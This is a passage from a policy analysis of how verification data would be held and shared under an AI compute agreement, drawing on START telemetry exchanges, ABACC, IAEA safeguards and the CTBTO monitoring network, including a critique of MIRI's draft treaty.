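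Bilateral custody prevents this kind of refusal for all the data already delivered. In exchange, State A loses control over who reads them.

### What the START treaties exchanged

During a test flight, a ballistic missile radios measurements of its performance to the ground. The *START I Treaty*, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in July 1991, required each side to broadcast all of this telemetry and to give the other side tapes of it after every flight test of a long-range missile. It banned encrypting or jamming the telemetry, sending it in narrow radio beams, and returning recorded data to earth in capsules instead of broadcasting it.

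The measurements helped each side check the other's compliance with the treaty's limits. One limit capped the combined throw-weight of each side's missiles, roughly the payload they could carry, at 3,600 tonnes. Another rule based the number of warheads counted for a new type of missile on the largest number it had carried in tests. Analysts who knew a missile's thrust could use its acceleration to calculate the mass it was pushing, and the telemetry also showed when the missile released each warhead.

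The U.S. State Department's annotated text of the *Protocol on Telemetric Information*, which the two presidents signed with the treaty, gives the detailed rules. The testing side had 65 days to deliver the tapes, a summary of each tape and an explanation of how the data were laid out. It also had to supply an acceleration profile with at least five values a second, each accurate to better than 0.1 metres per second squared. If the tapes were incomplete or unreadable, the receiving side could complain, and the testing side then had 45 days to explain the problem or send new copies. Each side could also buy the other's playback equipment.

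The protocol required the testing side to name parameters and give conversion factors only for the data needed to work out acceleration, stage separation and warhead release. American analysts therefore received all the numbers that a Soviet missile had broadcast, but labels only for those that mattered to the treaty. State A could try the same with chip telemetry by handing over every column of readings and labelling only power and time. That would probably protect little today, because software could quickly identify an unlabelled temperature or network-traffic column from the pattern of its values.

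The exceptions to the encryption ban were better designed. Each side could encrypt or encapsulate some measurements in up to eleven tests a year. Encryption could cover only data from the front section, which carried the warheads, and only after that section had separated from the rest of the missile. Data about the stages had to remain readable. The testing side could therefore hide some details of its warheads without hiding how much the missile could lift, which the treaty limited. An AI agreement could similarly leave chip-hours readable and encrypt customers' names.

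START I also had a database of missiles, launchers and bombers. Each side updated its entries every six months and notified the other of changes in between. Most notifications went through Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, permanently staffed offices in each capital that had to acknowledge a message within an hour.

An annex in the U.S. State Department's *Releasability of Telemetric Information* barred the receiving side from publishing the tapes or related data without agreement. Either government could share the material with officials who needed it for work on the treaty. The annex provided no way to check what else those officials did with it, and the other side could hardly have detected misuse. The Americans best able to judge whether a Soviet missile test complied with the treaty probably also assessed Soviet missiles for military planners.

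New START replaced the treaty and took effect in February 2011. It kept the database, but the parties exchanged far less telemetry. The new rules are in New START's telemetry annex, which the US Department of Defense publishes, and in the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, which the US government prepared for the Senate.

| | START I | New START |
|---|---|---|
| Missile tests covered | All | An equal number for each side, at most five a year |
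| Encryption | Banned, apart from some measurements in up to eleven tests a year | Banned for launches that a side might share, unrestricted for all others |
| Data from the warhead vehicles | Included, with exceptions | Excluded |
| Delivery | Within 65 days of each test | Within 60 days of a joint annual decision |

The new treaty needed less telemetry because it did not limit throw-weight, and it counted the warheads actually mounted on each missile, which inspectors could check on site. The two sides stopped sharing much of the data that was no longer needed to verify a limit. Similarly, an AI agreement that limited only the number of chips would have little use for a record of every training job.

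The exchange took a year to begin because the two sides first had to agree how much telemetry to share from each launch. The Bilateral Consultative Commission, the treaty's forum for settling such details, set the amount in February 2012 in *On the Amount of Telemetric Information on ICBM and SLBM Launches* (2012). On the same day, a second decision by the Bilateral Consultative Commission (2012) limited that year's exchange to one launch per side, conducted between 5 February and 31 December 2011. Delivery was due by early April 2012, so the data could have been up to 14 months old.

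Sharing telemetry from an equal number of launches could reveal more about one side's missiles than the other's. Before New START, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Russian negotiators objected to sharing telemetry because Russia was developing new missiles and the United States was not. On the American side, The Daily Signal objected that Russia would probably share data from tests of ageing missiles and encrypt data from new ones. Both objections would apply to AI. If two states each disclosed five training jobs a year, the more advanced developer would reveal more, and each would have reason to pick its least revealing jobs.

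Letting State B choose the jobs would help, but five would still be too few. If 1 per cent of the jobs at the example site broke the agreement, five picked at random would include one only about 5 per cent of the time. State B could make many more random checks if State A had committed to every record beforehand, a step the missile treaties never required.

New START's database gave each side a detailed and fairly current picture of the other's forces. When a crew removed a missile from its launcher, for instance, its government had to report the change within five days. Neither side could publish the other's data without agreement, except for a few totals. The ban on publishing coordinates, site diagrams and the identifiers of individual missiles was even stricter. *Where is the New START data* (2011) points out that the United States could still have published the rest of its own list,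 and says that keeping these details confidential does no harm.

Other countries lost information as a result. In *New START Data Exchange*, Kristensen quotes a US official saying that "all exchanges are classified and will not be subject to release", and warns that outsiders might learn less than before. If the United States and China exchanged chip records on the same terms, countries that had relied on the deal when limiting their own AI development would have to take the two governments' word that it was working.

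### What ended, and when

Russia and the United States stopped exchanging data under New START three years before the treaty expired. Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in early 2023 and demanded that the United States end its support for Ukraine. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* recounts that Russia then halted data exchanges, notifications and telemetry, and that the United States took matching steps. The State Department confirmed in a statement on 1 June 2023 that it had stopped providing telemetry and noted that Russia had failed to deliver its updated data in March, Inside Defense reported.

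New START's expiry on 5 February 2026 removed the remaining legal limits on US and Russian strategic nuclear forces, including the cap of 1,550 deployed warheads each. It also ended the treaty's right to inspections, which had already stopped in practice, and its ban on interfering with the other side's reconnaissance satellites. Russia had offered to keep the main limits, but the United States wanted a better agreement that included China. By August the two were not in dialogue, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). China was still resisting a three-way treaty in mid-November, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026).

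Bilateral custody therefore did not protect the exchange from an unrelated dispute. But neither government could take back the tapes and lists it had already delivered, so an American analyst can still compare a new Russian missile with one described in an old exchange. This is the main advantage of bilateral custody for State B, because under national custody a break in relations can end its access to old data as well as new. To protect State A, restrictions on using the data should continue after the agreement ends, even though State A could do little to enforce them.

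An American and Chinese version would also need an office in each country to receive the records, and the choice of office matters for secrecy. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that neither government has an institution that combines technical expertise in AI with the authority to act on it. Most of the US government's expertise in testing models is in a Commerce Department centre with no regulatory power. The National Security Agency has more influence and considerable expertise, but it is an intelligence service, so sending Chinese workload logs there would end even the appearance that verification is separate from espionage.

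### A joint agency of two states

Argentina and Brazil chose a different kind of bilateral custody, run by a joint agency. After years of suspicion about each other's nuclear programmes, they signed an agreement at Guadalajara in July 1991 that created the Brazilian–Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). The agency is based in Rio de Janeiro, and each government appoints two of the four members of its governing commission.

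Operators in Argentina and Brazil keep accounts of their nuclear material and report through their national authorities to ABACC, which checks the accounts against what inspectors find. Each country's inspectors visit the other's plants, but they work for ABACC during a mission, so the findings belong to the joint agency. Under a further agreement of December 1991, ABACC also passes accounting reports to the IAEA, which carries out its own verification.

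A joint agency has some advantages over a direct swap of tapes. The two governments can agree on one set of records and one way of interpreting them, and neither has to give a full copy to its rival's intelligence services. But ABACC's inspectors usually come from their countries' own nuclear institutions, and they take what they have learned back to them after a mission, even if they leave the files behind. Brazil dealt with this risk at its Resende enrichment plant by putting panels around the centrifuges, so that inspectors could verify the uranium going in and out without seeing their design.

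In an AI version of ABACC, American and Chinese engineers might check sites in each other's countries, while the joint agency stored the records. ABACC's success is only modest evidence that this would work. Argentina and Brazil had begun to reconcile before they founded it, neither had nuclear weapons, and the IAEA could alert the rest of the world if the two neighbours colluded or fell out. The United States and China would start with less trust and have more information worth stealing. A commission with equal votes could also deadlock over whether to open a record, giving the suspected state an effective veto.

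### How often treaties used each model

*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, compares the inspectors used in earlier treaties, drawing on an Uppsala University database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms-control treaties from 1959 to 2015. It found that bilateral treaties used the parties' own inspectors 95 per cent of the time. Multilateral treaties used institutional inspectors, such as those of the IAEA, 47.4 per cent of the time, compared with 4.9 per cent for bilateral treaties.

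Their explanation is mainly practical. Two states can manage inspections of each other, but a treaty with a hundred members cannot easily organise inspections between every pair. A neutral secretariat's findings are also harder to dismiss as political. They conclude that a multilateral AI treaty would need a purpose-built inspectorate, with continuous monitoring as its first layer and inspections of anomalies as its second.

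The figures show which inspectors negotiators chose, but not whether these choices worked, because the comparison does not measure how often inspectors caught violations or leaked secrets. It also leaves out treaties that negotiators failed to conclude, some of which may have failed because the parties could not agree on who would inspect. Bilateral treaties also differed from multilateral ones in more than the number of parties. Many dealt with the nuclear forces of two superpowers, which would have been very unlikely to let officials from a neutral agency near their missiles, however many states had signed.

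The sample is small too. The percentages are consistent with 58 of 61 bilateral mechanisms and 18 of 38 multilateral ones, so reclassifying a few mechanisms could push the multilateral figure above half. Several mechanisms may also come from the same treaty and so reflect a single negotiation.

Findings about inspectors also apply only indirectly to custody, because the person who inspects a site need not work for the organisation that stores the records. The most relevant finding is that institutional inspectors used remote monitoring, such as the IAEA's cameras, at eight to nine times the rate of the parties' own inspectors. Remote monitoring produces a steady stream of data, which an agency with a permanent staff is better placed to store than a visiting team. But states may instead create agencies because they have already decided to monitor continuously. Rivals with a bilateral AI agreement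 could still share a sensor network, though the missile treaties offer little precedent for one.

### The unfiltered copy in MIRI's draft agreement

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a full draft treaty that combines all these forms of custody, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025). An international agency, the Coalition Technical Body, would coordinate monitoring under an Executive Council whose only initial members would be the United States and China. The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a fifteenth of the size of Job 5512, and require reports on runs above 10^22.

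Each member would submit to the agency a register of every group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. The register would list the chips' location, type, quantity, network connections and, where available, serial numbers, and the member would update it at least every 90 days. Before starting a reportable training run, the member would have to give the agency access to all the training code and data. Monitoring of the chips could include cameras, power measurements, workload declarations and reruns.

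The draft protects the most sensitive material by keeping it at the data centre. Agency staff would have supervised access to training code and data, with logs of what they opened and safeguards against copying. They could review the material on site or through secure mechanisms approved by the agency. Inspectors could not remove data or electronic storage devices from the facility. A note lists the information to be protected, including health information, trade secrets and classified data.

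These rules would make it hard to carry off a large training dataset, but they would do less to stop an inspector from remembering an idea. Inspectors representing the United States and China would both have to be present and give written approval before a reportable run could start, and they would verify the training code. The draft somewhat reduces what they could learn by restricting such runs to methods on an approved list, so a lawful run should contain no secret breakthrough in training.

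Article X requires the agency to give the United States and China all the information it receives or generates, including declarations, monitoring data, inspection results and registers. The agency "does not filter or withhold information from the U.S. and PRC". The two governments would use this information in independent verification efforts that build on their intelligence services. In effect, the draft combines national custody of training data with bilateral custody of nearly everything else.

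Scher and colleagues believe that both governments will insist on verifying compliance through their own analysis, and that the two parallel efforts will add redundancy. The argument is persuasive for the two rivals. Neither is likely to stake its security on a summary by an agency that might be mistaken, infiltrated or under pressure from the other. Under START I, both sides received the tapes and did their own calculations. A rule against filtering also prevents the agency's director from quietly removing an awkward finding.

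The drawback is that the treaty would supply the data to intelligence services. Article X requires the agency to take precautions to protect commercial and state secrets, but the clause on unfiltered access doesn't limit what the United States and China may do with the material. It lacks even a weak restriction like START I's, which limited the data to officials working on the treaty. A Chinese analyst could use the American chip register to plan sabotage or to see which companies were expanding, and an American analyst could search the Chinese register for smuggled chips.

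The clause also conflicts with other parts of the draft. If an engineer in China told the agency about a hidden data centre, one paragraph would require the agency to protect the engineer's identity, while another forbids it to withhold anything from the Chinese government. If the United States submitted satellite images of the site, China would receive those too, and could learn what American satellites can see and move the chips before an inspection. The United States would probably keep its best intelligence to itself, although Scher and colleagues describe such intelligence as a key source of information for the coalition. The agency can also request copies of trained models. Article XIII denies other members access to models they did not train, but unfiltered access would seem to include these copies.

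Other members would have the weakest position. A third state, State C, would send the agency its register and monitoring data, and both superpowers would receive copies. State C would have no matching right to theirs, though the Executive Council may show sensitive information to countries it chooses to invite to its discussions. Membership would let State C keep using its chips and buy more with a presumption of approval, which may be reason enough to join. But State C would have to accept that two foreign intelligence communities could study its industry.

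A revised draft could fix some of this without giving up independent analysis. It could exempt whistleblowers' identities and trained models from the unfiltered copy. For intelligence from member states, it could adopt a practice that Scher and colleagues mention when discussing monitoring research: nobody may pass on shared intelligence without permission from the agency that supplied it. Reducing the flow of data about State C would be harder. The United States might suspect China of training a forbidden model in a friendly country, and China might suspect the same of America's allies, so each would also want the original records from those countries.

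## The IAEA model: the agency keeps the data and reports conclusions

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keeps its evidence and gives other states its conclusions, whereas MIRI's proposed agency would pass everything it learned to two governments. The IAEA uses inspections and instruments, together called safeguards, to check that states do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. By the end of June 2025 it had safeguards agreements in force with 191 states, according to its *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). Most follow a standard text from 1972, INFCIRC/153, under which a state accepts safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear material. The Additional Protocol, a 1997 supplement that gives the agency more information and access to more places, was also in force in 144 states.

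### From a camera to a conclusion

Suppose an IAEA camera overlooks a pond where a reactor operator stores spent fuel. The fuel contains plutonium, so the agency wants to know about every cask that leaves. The camera's electronics sign and encrypt each picture before it leaves the housing.

To seal a container, an inspector threads a wire or optical fibre through its lid and closes the loop with the seal, so that nobody can open the lid without leaving a trace. Inspectors used to send the common metal seals back to Vienna for checking, but they can check a newer type on the spot. An electronic model, the Active Universal Asymmetric Seal, relies on public-key (asymmetric) cryptography and was in use at eight facilities in four states by mid-2025.

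Cameras and seals together give the agency an unbroken record of what happened to material or equipment between inspections, which it calls continuity of knowledge. Without that record, inspectors might have to remeasure everything in storage.

In 2023 the IAEA had 1,376 surveillance cameras at nuclear facilities and verified 26,000 seals. It monitored 165 facilities by remote transmission, in which computers in Vienna or at a regional office fetch data directly from cameras and sensors. Its inspectors visited more than 1,380 facilities and other locations in 2024, according to its annual report, about eight times as many as it monitored remotely. The IAEA puts the reliability of its cameras, electronic seals and other unattended instruments above 99.9 per cent.

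The pictures go to the agency's own computers. Besides its headquarters, the agency has regional safeguards offices in Toronto and Tokyo. A custodian that keeps other states' evidence for decades needs backups as much as secrecy. The agency has a finished recovery site at the United Nations University for the Tokyo office, and is building up another at its laboratories in Seibersdorf, outside Vienna.

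Most of the pictures show nothing happening. At seven Canadian facilities, inspectors may now use image-recognition software to find the ones worth reviewing, which saves them a lot of time. If the camera over the pond shows a cask leaving on 9 May, the inspector checks for a matching shipment in the operator's accounts and a matching arrival at the receiving store. If the inspector finds no match, the agency asks the state to explain.

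A group of staff members then evaluates the state as a whole. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes the three streams of information such a group compares: what the state reports, what the agency's own inspections and instruments find, and everything else, such as news reports and tips from other governments. The cask might appear in two or three of these streams. Internal committees review the evaluation, and about once a year the agency draws a conclusion.

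The agency's conclusion summarizes thousands of pictures in part of a sentence. If a state has the standard agreement and the Additional Protocol, the agency may be able to conclude that all of the state's nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. It reached that conclusion for 74 states in 2023. The IAEA's *Nuclear Verification* explains that for states without the protocol, the agency concludes only that the material they declared remained in peaceful activities.

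### Who may see what

Paragraph 5 of INFCIRC/153, reproduced in the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), obliges the agency to take "every precaution" to protect commercial and industrial secrets and other confidential information. The agency may not publish what it learns or pass it to any state, organisation or person, with two exceptions. It may give specific information to its Board of Governors and to staff who need it for their work, but only as far as its safeguards duties require. It may also publish summaries of the nuclear material under safeguards if the Board decides to and the states concerned agree.

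| Reader | What the reader receives |
|---|---|
| Authorised safeguards staff | Pictures, seal data, declarations and inspection findings, as their duties require |
| The monitored state | An account of the agency's activities within 60 days, answers on disputed points within 30 days of the result, and yearly conclusions |
| The Board of Governors | A yearly implementation report, and specific details where necessary |
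| Everyone else | A public statement of conclusions, with a summary |

Article 10 of the Additional Protocol sets the deadlines for the agency to inform the monitored state. Under Article 4, the agency must give the state a chance to clear up an inconsistency before drawing any conclusion from it.

The Board has 35 member states. In 2024–25 they included the United States, China and Russia, so rivals of a monitored state can receive specific information about it. In an ordinary year, Board members need little of this information. In June 2025, for example, the Board took note of the implementation report for 2024 and authorised the agency to release the statement and its background summary.

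A state under suspicion loses more of its privacy. The IAEA sent its *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), dated 27 February and marked "For official use only", to the Board and the UN Security Council, and the website Iran Watch has since posted a copy. In June the agency sent member states a further, confidential report on Iran, and Reuters promptly saw it, according to Dawn's *IAEA report calls on Iran to fully cooperate, let inspections resume* (2026). A state that expects a dispute should therefore assume that the relevant details will reach its rivals and perhaps the press.

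Paragraph 8 limits the agency to the minimum information it needs. If a state regards the design of a nuclear facility as particularly sensitive, it can ask the agency to examine the documents on the state's own premises. Inspectors can then check there that the facility's layout allows effective safeguards. The state does not have to send the documents to the agency, but it must keep them available for further examination.

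The state also keeps the original accounts of its nuclear material. Under paragraph 7, the agency verifies the state's accounting system, partly through independent measurements, but does not replace it. An older text, INFCIRC/66, requires the records to be kept for at least two years. The IAEA therefore holds the reports it receives and the data it collects, while many of the underlying records stay with the state.

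The Additional Protocol covers data in transit and in storage. Article 14 obliges a state to permit and protect the agency's communications, including automatic transmission from cameras and other instruments. The agency may use satellite links and other direct channels after consulting the state. These arrangements must take account of the need to protect commercial secrets and sensitive designs. Article 15 requires a "stringent regime" against disclosure, with rules for handling confidential information, conditions of employment for staff, and procedures for breaches. The Board must approve the regime and review it periodically.

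### Protection inside the agency

The Board approved the present regime in 1997, when the Additional Protocol was about to widen the range of information states supplied. The agency's Department of Safeguards runs its own information security, classifying information by sensitivity and giving access on a need-to-know basis. According to the IAEA, the department keeps the more highly classified material on a network with no connection to the internet, so an outsider who broke into its ordinary office computers could not simply move on to that material.

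INFCIRC/66 also forbids individual staff members to disclose confidential information to anyone except the Director General and colleagues whom the Director General has authorised to receive it. Need-to-know access limits what one careless or disloyal employee can reveal. It works less well for staff who evaluate a whole state, because they need to compare nearly everything the agency knows about that state.

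States increasingly send their own reports through an encrypted website, the State Declarations Portal. Murray, Mock and colleagues describe the process in *How the State Declarations Portal Provides A Secure Communication Channel*. An official at the state's nuclear authority encrypts a file with the agency's public key and signs it with their own private key. To log in, the official needs a personal number and a code from a small device that generates a new code every minute. The portal rejects unencrypted files. The agency decrypts the file only after it reaches the department's secure network, and then checks the signature.

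Each official gives the agency a public key, so the agency can encrypt a reply for one, some or all of the state's users, and it signs the reply with its own private key. Both sides can look up earlier exchanges, which helps when the people who wrote them have left. By mid-2025, 127 states used the portal, along with the European Commission and ABACC, the joint Argentine and Brazilian agency.

Only the IAEA holds the private key to declarations sent through the portal, so it can open them without the state's help and no one else can read them in transit. This suits the IAEA's work, because a state that could block decryption could stop the agency from inspecting its accounts. But the state's secrets then depend entirely on the agency's staff and computers. Critics have accused the staff of leaking, and hackers have reportedly tried to break into the computers.

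The agency also shares evidence with outsiders for a few tasks. It sends inspection samples to a network that includes 26 qualified laboratories, among them American, Chinese and Russian ones, partly because expertise in nuclear analysis is scarce. An AI inspectorate would face the same difficulty if the best chip specialists worked in the countries it monitored.

### Cameras that two inspectorates share

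In the European Union, the IAEA often inspects the same plants as Euratom, the nuclear safeguards system run by the European Commission. Duplicate cameras would waste money and get in the operator's way, so the two inspectorates share equipment. Elsewhere, national authorities have supplied the IAEA with cameras for joint use and software for reviewing the data. The IAEA and the European Commission developed one of the main review programs, which the IAEA approved for more than 20 additional facilities in the year to June 2025.

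When two inspectorates share a camera, they must decide who holds its keys. The IAEA's account of joint-use equipment does not cover this, but the earlier problem of the seismic stations suggests an answer. The private signing key should stay inside the camera so that neither inspectorate can forge pictures, and both should hold the public key. The camera can encrypt one copy of each picture for the IAEA and another for its partner, so that each needs only its own decryption key.

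That solves the problem if the camera was built honestly. But whoever built it might have kept a copy of the signing key or added a way to replace the pictures, so the other inspectorate has to examine the camera and control any later repairs. The risk seems tolerable with Euratom, which is an inspectorate and does not operate the plant. It would be greater at the example site if State A's government supplied the sensors and also wanted to protect its leading AI company.

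One advantage of shared equipment for State A is that its own authority could check the international agency's reasoning and answer a false accusation, if it received the same signed data as the agency. This would not expose any secrets to the other side, because the data would be about State A and State B would receive none of it.

### Trusting a conclusion without the evidence

Other governments cannot examine the pictures behind a safeguards conclusion, so the agency tries to earn their trust by explaining its methods. It recently revised its procedure for deciding how much to check in each state. Staff estimate how long a state would need to make material for a weapon by each route, and they plan more frequent and intensive checks where that time is short or the material is especially sensitive. The agency explained the procedure to 25 members of the Board and to other interested states.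 It also appoints internal teams every year to re-examine its evaluations of selected states.

An outside government can judge from this whether the method is sensible, but not whether the staff applied it properly to a reactor it is worried about. The people who re-examine an evaluation work for the same department as those who wrote it.

The agency's conclusions are more believable because it sometimes declines to draw them. In January 2026, after attacks on Iran's nuclear sites had interrupted inspections, the agency warned Iran by letter that without the missing declarations, reports and access, it could not conclude that Iran had diverted no declared material. It later reported this warning to its Board (IAEA, 2026). The agency has also stopped drawing conclusions about states that still have an outdated exemption for countries with little nuclear material. There were 13 such states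 in mid-2025. Most were under no particular suspicion, but the agency lacked the reports and inspection rights it needed.

A powerful state may still prefer its own intelligence to the agency's conclusions. In March 2003 the IAEA told the Security Council that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme in Iraq. The United States and its allies invaded anyway, and later American searches confirmed that the agency had been right. The agency's confidentiality rules probably made little difference, since Washington had already decided how much weight to give its findings. An AI agency that monitored one superpower on behalf of another would report to a similarly sceptical government with a large intelligence service.

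MIRI's draft avoids this problem by giving both superpowers the raw data, which also supplies their intelligence services. Keeping the data confidential protects the monitored state much better, but it works only if the other side is willing to act on a conclusion it cannot check itself.

### The nuclear-weapon states choose what to offer

The IAEA has the least authority over the states an AI agreement would most need to bind. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not oblige the five nuclear-weapon states it recognises (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) to accept safeguards. Each has voluntarily offered to place some of its civilian nuclear activities under safeguards, which the agency applies at selected facilities. In 2021, for instance, the United States asked the agency to consider safeguarding plutonium it intended to bury in a geological repository.

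The Additional Protocol gives nuclear-weapon states similar freedom. They choose which of its measures to accept, whereas a state with a standard safeguards agreement must accept the protocol as a whole. A favourable conclusion about one American or Chinese facility is therefore weak evidence about the rest of the country, and nobody expects it to be more, because both countries openly possess nuclear weapons.

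An AI agreement could not work if states chose which data centres to offer for inspection. State A could open nine and train a forbidden model in the tenth. The IAEA's experience is mostly with states that have accepted far-reaching inspections of their whole civilian nuclear programme, so it offers little evidence that the United States and China would accept similar inspections of their chips.

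Even the standard agreement contains an exemption that would be dangerous in an AI agreement. Paragraph 14 lets a state withdraw nuclear material from safeguards for a military use that its treaty commitments do not forbid, such as powering a submarine. The state must tell the agency how much material it is withdrawing but need not reveal classified details of its use. If State A could withdraw 20,000 chips from monitoring in the same way, State B would know their number but could not tell whether they were processing radar images or training a banned model. Armed forces will want such an exemption. State B could accept it only if the exempted chips were too few for a forbidden run, or if some other method could limit how they were used.

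### The model at the example site

Krawec assesses 24 of the IAEA's verification tools, asking what each would look like for AI, how hard it would be to build, whether it needs international cooperation, who would want it, and how soon it could start. Krawec neither supports nor opposes an "IAEA for AI" in the study, and uses three of the tools as worked examples.

| IAEA tool | Proposed AI version | Feasibility |
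|---|---|---|
| Database of open sources | A public collection of news, research papers, company announcements and shipping data about AI | High |
| Voluntary reporting | Developers publish extra information, such as summaries of their computing use | Medium |
| Physical inventory listing | A confidential list of all hardware in a data centre | Low |

These ratings reflect how easily somebody could introduce each tool, not how well it would catch cheating. Independent researchers could start the database without anyone's consent, and it would need no custodian because its contents would already be public. The hardware list scores low because no international body yet has the power to demand it. It is also the only one of the three tools that raises a custody problem. Krawec suggests submitting the list privately to a central authority, as states do with their nuclear declarations, and expects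 confidentiality to make developers more willing to take part.

The example site's hardware list would include its 100,000 chips, the servers around them, and equipment for memory, storage, networking and cooling. The IAEA's rule of requiring only the minimum information needed would shorten this list. State B needs to know how the chips are connected, since that affects whether they can train one large model together. A detailed description of the cooling system is harder to justify, especially since it could help a saboteur.

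Nuclear accounting methods work well for counting chips. INFCIRC/153 defines material unaccounted for as the difference between the book inventory and the physical inventory. If a site began the year with 100,000 chips, received 2,000 and sent away 500, the books should show 101,500. If inspectors count 101,480, then 20 are missing. At a plant that handles uranium powder, small differences are normal because every measurement has some error. Chips can be counted exactly and have serial numbers, so an operator should be able to explain each missing one.

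The comparison with nuclear safeguards fails when the agency needs to monitor what chips are used for. Someone who wants to make a bomb from safeguarded uranium generally has to move it or process it further, which cameras and seals can detect. A chip can switch from permitted to forbidden work without leaving its rack, so even perfect pictures of the data hall would not reveal the change.

It would therefore also have to account for chip-hours. At the speed assumed for Job 5512, one chip-hour is 1.44 × 10^18 operations. A run of 10^24 operations, the ceiling in MIRI's draft, would take about 694,000 chip-hours, or 0.93 per cent of the site's total for March. This figure could serve as the equivalent of the IAEA's "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material needed for one bomb (8 kilograms for plutonium). The 2.4 million unexplained chip-hours in the earlier example would be enough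 for three forbidden runs. To rule out even one in March, the log would have to account for more than 99 per cent of the site's chip-hours. An operator might also spread a run over several months to stay below the limit in each.

The IAEA's division between records it receives and records it examines on site causes problems at this level of detail. Nuclear accounts list the quantity, composition and movements of material. They can be sensitive, but a country's most valuable nuclear secrets are usually elsewhere, for example in its centrifuge designs, so the state can send its accounts to Vienna and keep the designs at home. At the example site, the workload log is the equivalent of these accounts, and it may itself contain the most valuable secrets.

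The best solution is probably to extend paragraph 8 from designs to workload logs. The operator would keep the log in a room at the site and send the agency a cryptographic commitment to it every day. Inspectors would visit the room, compare entries with telemetry and chip counts, and take away only the results of their checks and the total chip-hours the log accounts for. A later team could use the commitments to verify that it was reading the same log. Paragraph 8 requires only that sensitive documents remain available, so adding a commitment would improve on the nuclear rule.

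On-site examination would make evaluation harder. In Vienna, analysts can compare a state's declaration with satellite images and a tip from another government. At the example site, they would have to bring that material into a building controlled by State A, where it might not stay secret, or remember what they had read on site and compare it at headquarters. State A could also close the room, which would leave the agency with its commitments, totals and earlier findings but without the log.

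Transmission from unattended instruments needs a similar change. State A might let the agency's cameras send encrypted pictures of doors and racks under a rule like Article 14. Sending all the site's telemetry would be much riskier, because State A could not read the stream once the sensors had encrypted it. At 80 megabytes a second, a one-terabyte model disguised as telemetry could leave the site in about three and a half hours. State A would fear theft through a rigged sensor, and State B would fear that the operator was exporting a forbidden model. Keeping the telemetry at the site and transmitting only the hash-tree roots, 46 kilobytes a day, would remove most of that danger.

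Other IAEA rules would need little change. Article 7 of the Additional Protocol allows "managed access", in which a state can restrict what inspectors see to protect commercial secrets, as long as the inspectors can still do their work. State A could cover screens and unrelated equipment, but not the chips that inspectors had come to count. The two-year minimum for keeping records would also be affordable, since the disks for one copy of two years' telemetry would cost about $228,000 at the price used earlier.

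The rule on choosing inspectors is more awkward, because paragraph 9 requires the agency to get a state's consent before assigning an inspector there. If the state objects, the agency must propose someone else, although repeated refusals can go to the Board. State A could use this right to keep out every citizen of State B. That would protect State A's secrets, but State B, which could not read the records itself, would have to rely on inspectors it had not chosen.

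The rules on the Board's access would need the most careful drafting, because State A and State B would both expect seats. Under the nuclear wording, State B could argue that it needed the full log entry for any disputed job. An AI agreement could instead list in advance the fields the agency may show the Board, such as the job's dates, the number of chips and the type of work, and withhold the customer's name from every government except State A's. Hashing each field separately would let the Board check the fields it saw.

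## The CTBTO model: every member state receives the data

Unlike the IAEA, which is also based in Vienna, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) gives its evidence to every member state and leaves each government to draw its own conclusions. The treaty opened for signature in September 1996 and bans all nuclear explosions. To detect them, the CTBTO uses four kinds of instrument, which pick up vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans, infrasound (sound too low for people to hear) in the air, and radioactive particles and gases.

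The treaty is not in force because all 44 states listed in its annex must ratify it first. The United States and China have signed but not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Meanwhile, a preparatory commission, also called the CTBTO, runs the monitoring system provisionally. According to the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the treaty has 187 signatories, and 293 of the 321 planned monitoring stations had passed certification by the end of 2025. The stations, communications network and data centre already operate. On-site inspections cannot start until the treaty takes effect, but the CTBTO trains inspectors and planned a full exercise in Namibia for 2026.

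### From a station to the national data centres

*CTBTO* (Coyne, Bobrov and colleagues, 2012), a chapter by members of the organisation's staff, describes how the network's main seismic stations record and package data. A seismometer in a vault or borehole measures ground motion at least 40 times a second. The station's equipment packs the readings into frames of ten seconds or less, signs the data from each sensor, and then signs the whole frame. In the newer of two formats, each frame also has a sequence number. The data stream also indicates whether the lid of the vault is open.

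The frame then travels to the International Data Centre in Vienna, often by satellite. A station of this type must deliver at least 98 per cent of its expected data, and 97 per cent must arrive within five minutes. The station keeps at least a week of readings in reserve. After an outage, it sends the newest data first and the missing data later.

Computers in Vienna check the signatures. Data that fail the check are not used in the search for explosions, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014). Software then works out which signals at different stations came from the same event. The CTBTO's *International Data Centre* explains that members receive automatic lists one, four and six hours after an event, and a version corrected by analysts within two days. Evidence from radioactive particles takes longer, because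 the wind may take days or weeks to carry them to a station.

Member states receive all this through their national data centres, which are usually earthquake institutes or radiation agencies. These centres can check the station's signature themselves, so a government does not have to rely on the CTBTO's assurance that the data are genuine.

Distributing the records also protects them from loss. A Sandia paper, *Initial CTBT international monitoring system security findings and recommendations* (1996), listed the data centre as a potential single point of failure. The CTBTO has since duplicated the centre's computer network. Any national centre that keeps its own copies adds further protection, which would be missing if the custodian shared no data.

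### Access to everything, without a verdict

Article IV of the treaty, reproduced in Nuke Watch's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty*, requires the secretariat to make "all data, both raw and processed" available to every member. The treaty's protocol, included in the U.S. Department of State's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)*, leaves the final judgement about any event to the member states.

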